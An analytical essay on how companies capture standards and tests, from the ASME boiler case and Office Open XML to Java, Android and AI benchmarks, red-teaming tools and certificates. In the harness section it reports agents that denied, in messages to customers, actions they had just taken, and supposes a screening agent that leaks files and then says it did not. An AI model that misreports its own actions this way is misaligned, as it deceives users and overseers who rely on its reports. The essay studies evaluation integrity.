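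Hydrolevel heard about the reply months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier reply. At the suggestion of James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, it added a warning about delays. Customers continued to avoid Hydrolevel. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the affair in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. The committee never discovered that James had been involved in the original question. His involvement became public in 1975, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

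A 1973 memo is unusually good evidence of intent and leaves little doubt about why M&M valued James's seat. In it, an M&M executive recommended keeping James on, citing how well James got code committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with a market share of more than 70%. The memo is weaker evidence of how much James achieved, because a recommendation may exaggerate a colleague's importance and a good product could also have won much of that share.

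### When a standards body has to pay

Hydrolevel sued within months of the testimony. Before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, leaving ASME as the only defendant. The Supreme Court therefore never had to rule on any defence the other two might have offered.

ASME argued that Hardin and James had acted for their employers, and that it had neither approved their scheme nor benefited from it. It also objected that antitrust damages, which US law triples, are a punishment and should not be imposed on an innocent non-profit organisation. The trial judge had told the jury to find ASME liable only if it had approved the men's actions or they had acted in its interests, and the jury still found it liable.

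The Supreme Court upheld the finding of liability by six votes to three. Five of the six held that a standards body is liable when its officials break antitrust law with "apparent authority", a broader rule than the jury had been asked to apply. Officials have apparent authority when outsiders have good reason to think they speak for the organization. Customers believed the letter because ASME's name was on it. Blackmun argued that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees did.

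In his dissent, Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had led to an initial judgment of more than $7 million, about nine times what the two companies behind the scheme had paid in total. The appeals court had already found this sum excessive and ordered a new calculation. Powell feared that ASME would protect itself by no longer answering questions, which would make boilers less safe.

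ASME chose instead to publish all written technical questions about its codes together with its replies. While reviewing the replies for publication, it found a few that needed correcting. A company that plants a question now has to expect its competitors to read the answer. This supports the majority's view that a standards body can make fraud harder without giving up useful work.

Powell's concern about the size of the penalty was still reasonable. In 2004 Congress let standards bodies limit their liability to actual damages, rather than triple damages, by notifying the authorities of their work. The majority had also said that the case was not a dispute over an honest interpretation with reasonable safety grounds, so a committee that rejects a product because it is dangerous is in a much better position than Hardin was.

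The threat of a lawsuit gives a standards body a good reason to watch its own officials, but the Supreme Court's ruling came eleven years after the letter, far too late for Hydrolevel. Liability also works only if the victim finds out what happened, and Hydrolevel found out because a former customer happened to mention the letter.

### Filling the room: Office Open XML

James and Hardin could work almost alone, but Microsoft needed the votes of dozens of countries when it sought an international standard for its office documents in 2007.

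Governments had begun to ask for documents in open formats so they could read their own archives without depending on one company. ISO had approved such a format, OpenDocument, in 2006, with strong support from Microsoft's competitors IBM and Sun Microsystems. A purchasing rule that accepted only ISO formats could have shut Microsoft Office out of government contracts. Microsoft took its new format, Office Open XML, to the industry association Ecma International, which adopted it in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and its sister body, the IEC.

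Ecma used the fast-track procedure, which lets a recognised organisation put a finished standard to a vote of the national standards bodies without an ISO committee drafting it first. The national bodies had about six months to examine more than 6,000 pages, or over 30 pages a day. That deadline alone favoured the company that already knew the format.

Many new members joined the national committees that decided their countries' votes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined shortly before the meeting in August 2007, and the committee voted yes by a wide margin. A Microsoft employee had written to partners and suggested they might receive marketing support if they took part. Microsoft later called this one employee's mistake and said it had quickly corrected it. Joining shortly before the vote was within the rules, but the Swedish standards institute annulled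 the result a few days later because one company had voted more than once. There was no time for a second vote, so Sweden abstained.

At the international level, about ten countries also became full voting members of the responsible committee shortly before the ballot closed, and most voted yes. They were entitled to do so, and each may have had its own reasons.

Even so, the first ballot failed in September 2007. Approval required at least two-thirds of voting full members to vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all voting countries to vote no. Only 53% of voting full members voted yes, far short of the threshold, and 26% of all voting countries voted no, which was one vote over the limit.

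The national bodies had sent in thousands of comments. Ecma grouped them into about 1,000 and proposed an answer to each. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, discussed a minority of the answers one by one and settled most of the rest in a single vote. Countries could then change their positions, and enough did to raise support among full members to 75% and cut the share of no votes to 14%. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against how the process had been run. ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008 and published the standard that November.

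There was a real case for making Office Open XML a standard. People had stored billions of documents in Microsoft's older formats, and Microsoft had designed Office Open XML to carry over their features, which OpenDocument did not try to do. Competitors used to work out much of how Microsoft's formats worked by trial and error. Now they had a public description and Microsoft's promise not to sue over the patents they needed, and programs such as LibreOffice and Google Docs can open and save these files. The standard's opponents also had interests at stake. IBM clearly stood to gain if governments insisted on OpenDocument, and Microsoft accused it of trying to use ISO to limit customers' choice.

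The failed first ballot also improved the text. The final standard separated a clean "strict" version from a "transitional" one that preserved old quirks. But Microsoft Office could not save files in the strict version until its 2013 edition, so for years a competitor that followed the strict version was not compatible with the files people exchanged.

Whether this was capture depends on what you think the public needed. Microsoft wanted the standard and worked hard to get it, which easily meets two of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. It is much harder to show that the public lost from having two document standards, one of which described the files most offices already used. The episode is better evidence of how easily a company's partners can fill a committee with no limit on new members.

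A company that packs a standards vote with recruits may break the law, at least in the US. In 1980 steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring, and the plastic pipes lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that one of these companies could not claim the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying a government. That case involved a plan to exclude a competitor's product, whereas approving Office Open XML left OpenDocument on the market.

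### A test suite that users of free software couldn't accept

Nobody in the dispute over Java challenged the text of the standard. Java is a programming language and the software that runs programs written in it. Its main attraction is that the same program should run on any computer with a compatible version of Java. Sun Microsystems created Java and later set up the Java Community Process, in which companies and individuals wrote its specifications together.

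One member led the work on each specification and, as the Apache Software Foundation explained in an FAQ, had to supply a reference implementation and a conformance test suite, the set of tests that a new version must pass to count as compatible. Passing earned the new version a compatibility label and a licence to the patents that anyone following the specification would necessarily infringe. The owner of the test suite therefore controlled access to both the label and the patents.

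Sun owned the main edition of Java. In May 2005 Apache, a charity that develops free software, started Harmony, a version of Java written from scratch. It asked Sun for the test suite in August 2006. Sun was willing to supply it free, but the licence limited the "field of use", meaning what people could do with the tested software. Apache gave the example of a desktop computer running Harmony, which its owner could use freely on a desk, but not inside a closed cabinet as a shopping mall information kiosk or as part of an airport X-ray machine.

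Open-source licences don't allow restrictions on what people use the software for, so Apache couldn't accept these terms and still publish Harmony as open source. Sun could truthfully say that the test suite was available, although a project like Harmony couldn't use it. Apache could release Harmony without the tests, but couldn't call it compatible or assure users that they were safe from patent claims.

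In *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, Magnusson (2007) set out Apache's case and gave Sun 30 days to offer acceptable terms or explain publicly why it could not. The agreement all members had signed barred a specification leader from imposing conditions that limited anyone's right to create or distribute independent versions, and it required free patent licences for every compatible version. Apache had already signed more than 15 test-suite licences with Sun for other parts of Java, and none of them limited the field of use.

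Both sides seemed to accept the basic facts, according to RedMonk's *Apache's Open Letter to Sun* (2007), an analyst's comment from the same day. They disagreed about what the agreement required. Magnusson accused Sun of protecting part of its commercial Java business. The accusation is plausible because Sun earned fees from Java on phones and other devices, and a certified free version could have replaced the paid one.

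### How Apache lost the vote

Oracle bought Sun in early 2010 and kept the restriction. In October it told the Java executive committee that it would not license the test suite to Harmony without the restriction. The Apache Software Foundation's *Public statement about Oracle's decision on the TCK's FOU* (2010), an extract from its board minutes, lists options ranging from abandoning Harmony to suing Oracle. According to the foundation's *Statement by the ASF Board on recent Java-related events*, IBM decided to put less work into the project because of Oracle's announcement.

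Silicon UK's *Apache Blasts Oracle As It Resigns From JCP* reported that in December the committee approved the next two versions of Java by 12 votes to 3, with Apache, Google and the independent member Tim Peierls voting against. Apache resigned from the committee on 9 December. Peierls resigned too, and another independent member, Doug Lea, had already left over the same issue.

The Apache Software Foundation noted in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* that most members, including Oracle, had said publicly that such restrictions had no place in the process. But the members could not vote on the licence by itself. Voting no to defend Apache's rights would have delayed new versions of Java that their own products depended on, while most of the benefit would have gone to Apache. A committee that can only accept or reject a whole package has little power over the terms of the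 tests inside it.

Don Deutsch, Oracle's vice president for standards, said that the company licensed its test suites on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory terms" and accused Apache of prolonging years of stagnation, according to eWeek. After Apache resigned, Oracle added that it had to keep Java uniform for millions of developers, in a statement reposted in LXer's *Oracle Response to Apache Departure from JCP* (2010).

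Uniformity is a good reason to make everyone pass a test suite, but it doesn't explain the limit on the field of use. A copy of Harmony that passed every test would be just as compatible in an X-ray machine as on a desktop computer. A stronger defence would have been that Sun had paid for much of Java's development and needed device makers' fees to fund more of it. That is an argument for charging for Java, but Apache read the members' agreement as ruling out charging in this way, and no court ever decided whether Apache was right.

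Apache closed Harmony in 2011. The Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF's Position on Oracle's TCK License* reports that other Apache projects lost access to Oracle's test suites when their existing licences expired. Red Hat had published the test suite for a smaller Java specification under Apache's own open licence, so restrictive terms were not technically necessary.

Java's users lost less than Apache did. Sun had released most of its own version as free software under the name OpenJDK, and IBM moved its efforts there. Users could still get Java without paying, but they lost a fully independent version, written without the owner's code, and with it a possible check on the owner (a later section covers how well such checks work).

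### Android's compatibility tests

Google had used part of Harmony's code in Android, its operating system for phones, and soon controlled a test suite of its own. Android is open source, so anyone can copy it and build a modified version, called a fork. Google's own apps are not open source, and a phone maker needs Google's permission to install them. The most important is the Play Store, where most users get their other apps.

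To get the apps, a phone had to pass Google's Compatibility Test Suite and meet a written definition of compatibility. Gruber (2011) pointed to a licence clause that let Google change both at will until it had certified the phone. A manufacturer could therefore design a phone to meet the rules and find that Google had changed them before certifying it.

Skyhook, which sold software for locating phones, said this happened to it. Motorola had chosen Skyhook's software over Google's free equivalent in 2010. Skyhook's chief executive, Ted Morgan, alleged in Xconomy's *Skyhook, Fighting for Its Life in Suit Against Google, Cries Foul* (2010) that Google rewrote its standards the following week specifically to make phones with Skyhook's software fail. According to Engadget's *Internal emails reveal Google's desperation over Skyhook's Android deal with Motorola*, Google told Motorola that the software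 made its Droid X phone incompatible, and Motorola dropped the software.

Google called the complaint "baseless" and argued that Skyhook's software contaminated its location data, which Motorola disputed. BGR reported that the manager of Android's compatibility programme had written in an internal email that Google was "using compatibility as a club to make them do things we want". The email shows that at least one manager saw the tests as a source of power over phone makers, but it doesn't establish that Google rewrote a rule to exclude Skyhook. The Massachusetts courts eventually ruled for Google.

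### The agreement not to sell other versions

In the European case, Google applied the same tests even to devices without any Google apps. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store also had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which required every Android device they sold to meet Google's compatibility rules. A maker that launched even one phone with an incompatible fork risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones.

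Suppose a manufacturer sells 20 million phones a year with Google's apps and earns €10 on each, or €200 million. It wants to try a fork of Android on 100,000 phones and expects to earn €20 on each, or €2 million. Few sensible managers would put €200 million at risk for that, however good the fork was. Google could deter the experiment without failing the fork in any test, by making certification of one product depend on what the manufacturer did with its other products.

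In July 2018 the European Commission found that this was an abuse of Google's dominant position. It also objected to other contracts, such as those requiring phone makers to install Google's search app and browser, and fined Google €4.34 billion in total. On Google's first appeal, in 2022, the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected the part of the decision on some revenue-sharing deals and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in a press release, *Google Android* (2026), that Google had lost its final appeal and that the reduced fine stood.

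The finding against the tests was narrow, despite the large fine. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), the judges recalled that the Commission had never disputed Google's right to demand compatibility from phones that carry its apps. The abuse was only in applying the same demands to phones that don't. The Commission therefore did not have to show that any particular compatibility rule was unfair, which means a vendor's test can be technically sound and still be part of an illegal arrangement.

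Six of the largest phone makers refused to build devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android, and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The General Court also relied on internal documents showing that the agreements were partly meant to keep versions of Android that Google hadn't approved off the market.

Google replied that Fire OS failed for other reasons. It lacked the Play Store and the Google code that many apps needed, and Google was free to keep both to itself. Phone makers might therefore have refused Fire OS even without the agreement. The judges accepted that there could have been other causes, but held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the agreements. The Commission had shown by other means that the agreements closed off the market these phone makers could have offered. This is enough to establish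 an infringement, but it does not show how many forks would have succeeded, and therefore how much the agreements harmed the public.

### Did the tests hold Android together?

Google's main defence was that its rules kept Android from splitting into incompatible versions. Its 2016 statement, *Android*, argued that such fragmentation had already damaged two older operating systems, Unix and Symbian. If every manufacturer changes Android in its own way, developers have to write and test several versions of each app. Google said that more than 24,000 devices from over 1,300 brands ran Android, and that 94% of those who answered the Commission's questions on fragmentation thought it harmed the platform. An earlier reply, *Android has helped create more choice and innovation on mobile*, stressed that the agreements were voluntary.

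The argument about fragmentation is strong, within limits. Buyers of an Android phone expect apps to work, and a common test is a sensible way to ensure that. The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many people could think fragmentation harmful without thinking that Google should ban forks. Calling the agreement "voluntary" also overstates how much choice phone makers had, since they had to sign it to get the Play Store, which the General Court described as a must-have.

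The General Court rejected the defence mainly because Google could protect compatibility among phones with its apps by testing those phones, without keeping forks off phones that made no claim to be compatible. If Google was worried that buyers would blame it for a bad fork, it could have reserved the Android name for approved devices. Google said that trade marks would not be enough but, in the court's view, gave no detailed evidence. The court also saw no sign that forks threatened the survival of a platform as strong as Android.

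Google's best argument is that the agreements may have made Android strong, so Android's rapid growth doesn't prove that they were unnecessary. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't resolve this question, because it hears appeals only on points of law and treated the complaint as an attempt to reargue the facts. Under EU law, a dominant company has to prove that its conduct was justified, so the uncertainty counted against Google.

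The Commission's decision changed the contracts long before the last appeal ended. *Complying with the EC's Android decision* (Lockheimer, 2018) announced that from 29 October 2018 companies that distributed Google's apps could also build incompatible phones and tablets for Europe. Google kept its compatibility tests. According to a note by the law firm Skadden, *EU Fines Google €4.34 billion for Alleged Abuse of Dominant Position* (2018), the Commission had accepted that Google could run a "reasonable, fair and objective system" to make sure that devices with its apps worked properly.

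An authority that certifies AI agents could use the same distinction. It could reasonably require an agent to pass the test for hidden instructions before certifying it. It would be much harder to justify a private certifier withdrawing certificates from all of a company's agents because the company also sold an uncertified one under another name. The comparison is imperfect because an uncertified agent that leaks files can hurt people who never chose it, while an incompatible phone mostly inconveniences its owner. But if a product is too dangerous to sell without a certificate, that requirement should come from a law rather than a certifier's contract.

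### Known cases and unknown frequency

A company can gain control of a standard without falsifying any test results, so someone looking only for rigged scores would have missed all four cases. M&M used an unofficial reply on ASME letterhead, Microsoft benefited from a fast procedure and friendly new members, Sun used a licence, and Google used a contract. Each company also had a technical argument that was at least partly right, which helps explain why outsiders found it hard to object at the time.

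These cases can't be used to estimate how often capture occurs, because they are famous for having gone wrong or seeming to. The opponents also included IBM, Amazon and a charity with many programmers, all of which had the means to object publicly. Hydrolevel had fewer resources, and its case might never have reached a court if James had not testified. There are no lawsuits to record the committees that did their work honestly or the companies that gave up after an unfavorable letter.

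ASME's own figures illustrate the problem. Suppose it received 25,000 questions a year about boilers and interested companies had rigged one answer in a thousand. That would be 25 rigged answers a year, but the public might still have heard of only one case, since ASME's own investigation cleared everyone involved in it. Companies could just as well have rigged only one answer in the whole history of the code.

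A random sample of the interpretations that ASME now publishes would be more informative. Researchers could draw a few hundred, find out who asked each question and whose products gained from the answer, and have independent engineers judge whether the answer was right. They could do the same for an AI standard if its committee published its interpretations from the start, along with the names and employers of the people who requested or wrote them.

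## Who owns the tools, benchmarks and certificates used to test AI

Two honest laboratories may get noticeably different scores for the same AI model, whereas their results for the same boiler cutoff should be nearly identical. An AI model's score depends on the software that presents the questions and marks the answers, so whoever owns that software can influence results without changing the standard.

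### How the same model gets different scores

The best-known example dates from 2023, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a ranking in which Meta's model LLaMA did much worse than in Meta's own paper. Both used MMLU, a test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the programs that ran the test.

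| Model | Original Berkeley program | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The Berkeley program checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. HELM had the model write its answer and gave a point only for the right letter. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the probabilities the model gave to each full answer, letter and text together. The programs also worded the questions slightly differently.

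With a pass mark of 50%, LLaMA-65B would have passed in two of the three programs and Falcon-40B in all three. LLaMA-65B got its worst score in the program where the small Falcon-7B got its best. In the other two, Falcon-7B did hardly better than guessing.

There is no sign that anyone did this on purpose, and contributors soon changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original. Hugging Face could explain the two conflicting numbers only because all three programs were public.

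Testing AI agents requires additional software. An agent's model works inside a scaffold, a program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Many recent papers also call the scaffold a harness, but the test harness is a separate program. An adapter must connect the scaffold to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A poor adapter could therefore easily lower a small vendor's score more than any weakness in its agent.

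The choice of scaffold also affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases in a simulated bank, with rules that paraphrase EU law. One model ranked first, handling 93.6% of the cases correctly, when a second copy of it reviewed each action. It ranked last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of being given them. Another model's score hardly changed.

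In 26% of the violations in the experiment, the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken. A test harness that read only the conversation would have recorded these as correct refusals. The screening agent from the earlier examples could likewise email the candidates' files to a stranger and then report that it hadn't.

Some of the apparent effect of scaffolds may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that solved 11 of 15 tasks in one run and 13 in an identical second run, while changing the scaffold moved scores by up to four tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the choice of model moves scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold. In Huyut's data, the evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

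So the software around a weak model probably won't lift it above a much stronger one. The risk is greater when two products score close together, or when one scores near the pass mark. Most of these studies vary the agent's own scaffold, which its vendor controls. There is less evidence on how much the test harness affects agents' scores, and the adapter result is the most relevant.

### OpenAI buys a testing tool

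A company that owns a test has an opportunity to distort it, but to show influence, a critic needs evidence that someone used this kind of position to change a test, its results or what the public learns about them.

Promptfoo is a program for red-teaming AI systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy the company behind it, and said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted its tools. That would be more than 125 companies, whereas The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* counts "30-plus". The gap may come from counting every company where even one team uses the free version, since the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that "teams at" more than 25% of these companies rely on the tool. They also report 130,000 active developers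 a month, a large number for a company of 23 people.

Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and keep working with many companies' models. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project, but planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Frontier would include, as standard, automated tests for prompt injection and data leaks, and records that customers could use to show compliance. A customer could then buy the agent, the test and the test report from the same vendor.

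The purchase seems to have gone through within a week, since Promptfoo announced on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI. Promptfoo kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code.

In June, OpenAI began closing its testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. It made Evals read-only from 31 October and scheduled its shutdown for 30 November. In a guide to the move, OpenAI (2026) tells customers how to rebuild their tests by hand and warns that some scores may not match the old ones. One customer, cboisen, wrote in *Deprecation notice* that they could not find an export button mentioned in the guide.

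OpenAI's older product, Evals, locked customers in to a small degree by keeping their tests and results in OpenAI's own dashboard. OpenAI has moved these customers to Promptfoo, which it also owns. Promptfoo is easier to leave because it keeps the tests in a file that customers can store with their own code and take elsewhere.

The open code does not include every attack, however. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, some run only on the company's servers unless the customer has the enterprise edition. One of these is the module for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that the screening agent has to resist, so a rival that copied the open code would still lack that module.

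Promptfoo also receives the prompts and the tested system's replies if customers use its hosted grading, which is the default for those without an OpenAI account to connect. A competitor of OpenAI that tested its agent this way would reveal to an OpenAI company which attacks worked. The competitor can avoid this by choosing another grader. The program also uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the attacks unless the customer picks another model, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. Promptfoo may well have had all these settings before the sale, so they aren't evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

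Huyut cites research in which language models acting as judges favoured their own outputs, so OpenAI's models might do better in tests that an OpenAI model writes or marks. Researchers could check by running the same agents several times, with a different company's model as attacker and grader each time. Until such a comparison finds a bias, the evidence shows only that the purchase gives OpenAI an opportunity to favour its own models. The open licence limits that opportunity but doesn't remove it.

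### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and in 2025 it became a company, LMArena.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined the Chatbot Arena leaderboard using experiments and records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large providers had tested many private versions of a model and published results only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

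Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from these votes, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received about 30%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a small model on different mixtures. Increasing the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena questions. Its score on MMLU did not improve, so it had learned to please Arena voters without becoming more knowledgeable.

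Testing many versions can raise a score in two ways. The first is luck. If a provider enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance moves each copy's rating by about 8 points in either direction, the best copy will be about 16 points above its true rating on average. Singh and colleagues saw such luck on a small scale when they entered the same model twice and got ratings 17 points apart. The second is choosing the version whose style voters like most, which raises the true rating on the Arena but may not make the model more useful elsewhere.

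LMArena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that a provider who submits fewer models than another has not been treated unfairly. It disputed how Singh and colleagues had counted open models. It also said that providers couldn't choose their highest test score to report, because it published a score only for the model they released.

The last point is a good answer to the problem of luck if most votes come after release. If the luckiest copy kept its 3,000 private votes and then received 12,000 new ones, its advantage would shrink from 16 points to about 3. But new votes don't correct for style, because the new voters like the same styles as the old ones.

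In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 had taken second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from providers, and changed the policy.

Meta used a rule that LMArena had made, and the public saw a misleading rank for several days. This is evidence of influence over results, but not that LMArena wrote the rule to favour Meta. Voters and readers weren't locked in, since they could leave at any time. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which sells models that compete in the same ranking. The university co-authors had less at stake, and LMArena's own correction of Llama 4's rank supports part of the paper's argument.

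In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, which made its incentives more like those of a rating agency.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so developers couldn't train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

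OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known any of this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3 (the next section covers such contracts). He accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

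In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. The lower score has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing time and a better scaffold, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. LLaMA's two MMLU scores raised the same problem, but in this case outsiders couldn't inspect OpenAI's original run.

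The 50 solutions that Epoch withheld allow a weak check. A model that had trained on the other 250 solutions should do worse on those 50 problems. But 50 is a small sample, so for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

OpenAI clearly influenced what the public knew, since its contract kept a relevant fact undisclosed until its own model had set the record. It also had an opportunity to influence the scores. A developer that holds the problems can practise on them, or use them to choose between versions of its model, without ever training on an answer. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either.

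A decent argument for the arrangement is that someone has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems, and the companies that want the benchmark are the obvious customers. The arrangement would have been much less objectionable if OpenAI had not received the solutions and Epoch had named it as the funder from the start.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with an insurer behind it

AIUC-1 is a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose business is certifying, auditing and insuring AI agents, according to the audit firm Schellman. AIUC, whose founders include former Anthropic staff, developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

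AIUC also decides who may audit against the standard. The first authorised auditor was Schellman, according to Fieldguide (2026), a company certified against the standard. Coalfire (2026) and Sensiba have since announced provisional accreditation. Sensiba also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but its accreditation for that work came from ANAB, an American accreditation body that doesn't own the ISO standard. AIUC both owns AIUC-1 and accredits its auditors, so an auditor that annoyed AIUC would have no separate body to protect its status.

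The AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of buyers that KPMG describes as more than 250 security leaders from large US companies, advises on the standard. This is a good sign, because they have every reason to want agents that don't leak their data. But KPMG, which has joined the consortium, also holds a certificate for one of its own agents, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with it. KPMG could end up helping to shape the standard, holding a certificate under it and auditing other companies against it.

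Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be careful that credit rating agencies never had, since they didn't pay when a bond they had rated AAA defaulted. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. Suppose it earns 40,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, and that passing this agent raises the chance of a 5 million claim by two percentage points. The expected cost is 100,000, so AIUC should refuse if it bears the whole risk. But if it passed 90% of the risk on to other insurers, its own expected cost would be only 10,000, and it would gain by certifying the agent.

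The insurer also has reason to guard only against losses that lead to a claim, and nobody can file a claim for a leak that is never traced. One of the two men behind the boiler letter was an executive at a boiler insurer, so an insurer's involvement guarantees very little by itself.

In autumn 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the two now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a widely used type of auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. The joint offering includes a new round of tests every quarter. This is an advantage over a certificate that examines only how a company is managed, because agents and attacks both change quickly.

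The partnership could also make AIUC-1 much harder to avoid. Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, and they may start asking for AIUC-1 too if auditors offer the two together. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, has added it to its public register of certified services. Each step helps buyers and strengthens the network effect in AIUC's favour.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, argues in the same article that assessors should disclose their commercial relationships and that a firm that helped design a company's safeguards shouldn't judge them without scrutiny. Schellman would benefit from rules that favour established audit firms, but the principle is sound and applies equally to owners of standards. AIUC could publish how many applicants fail, how often insured agents lead to claims, and how much of the risk it keeps.

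No public evidence suggests that AIUC has changed the standard to suit itself or certified an agent that should have failed. Companies are not locked in, since the certificate is voluntary and they can choose ISO/IEC 42001 or commission their own tests. But AIUC has an unusually large opportunity to misuse the standard, because it controls the standard's text, the list of auditors and part of the insurance.

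### When a company's test takes the place of a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that the problem starts before anyone buys a tool or rigs a result. Standards have authority because experts and affected groups agree on them through a recognised procedure. In older industries, tests then check whether products meet the agreed standard. In AI, the tests come first, and companies design and advertise their own. Politicians and journalists talk about these tests as though they were standards, which gives them authority without the procedure that would justify it.

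When a developer publishes a test for child safety or election misinformation, it also presents itself as an expert on the subject. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this makes self-regulation look reasonable and shifts decisions away from people who know the subject but don't build AI. The test involves political choices, such as whose harm counts, and reporting the result as a single percentage hides them.

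Abdu and Jacobs rely on quotations and company websites, so they have better evidence of what companies say than of what effect it has. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation. It can also be read differently, because Amodei said the money was needed so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", and he was right that the tests were immature.

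Abdu and Jacobs would prefer to deliberate on a standard first and develop tests afterwards, which is attractive for legal requirements. The European experience makes this look harder, since companies also make up a large part of the AI standards committee there and its work is well behind schedule. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry often had an outsized role in older standards, and they don't expect a formal procedure to solve the problem by itself.

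### Copying, switching and replacing

Anyone can copy open code, which some people give as a reason to worry less about ownership. The argument is strong where the code is the whole product, as it was with the MMLU programs. It is weaker for Promptfoo, whose server-side attacks are not open, and it hardly applies to the others. A copy of Chatbot Arena's software would have no voters, and a copy of AIUC-1's text would have no auditors. FrontierMath can't be open without giving away the answers.

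Users can also run several tools and compare the results. Langfuse, which sells a rival to Promptfoo, tells customers they can use both, but acknowledges that it has no equivalent to Promptfoo's red-teaming. Customers can therefore replace Promptfoo's ordinary tests more easily than its simulated attacks. Inspect, the UK government's free test harness, works with models from many companies, as UK AISI's *Model Providers* shows. Comparing tools catches errors like LLaMA's 48.8% score, but it helps much less once a law or a large buyer requires a particular harness.

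The third reply is that benchmarks don't last long enough for a vendor to capture them. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company replaced the tests in its model ranking after about a year because models had become too good at them and some had probably seen the questions in training. More recently, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes a new version of an agent test that drops eight of the previous 74 tasks and revises 20 others. A vendor that had tuned its agent to the old tasks would lose some of its advantage.

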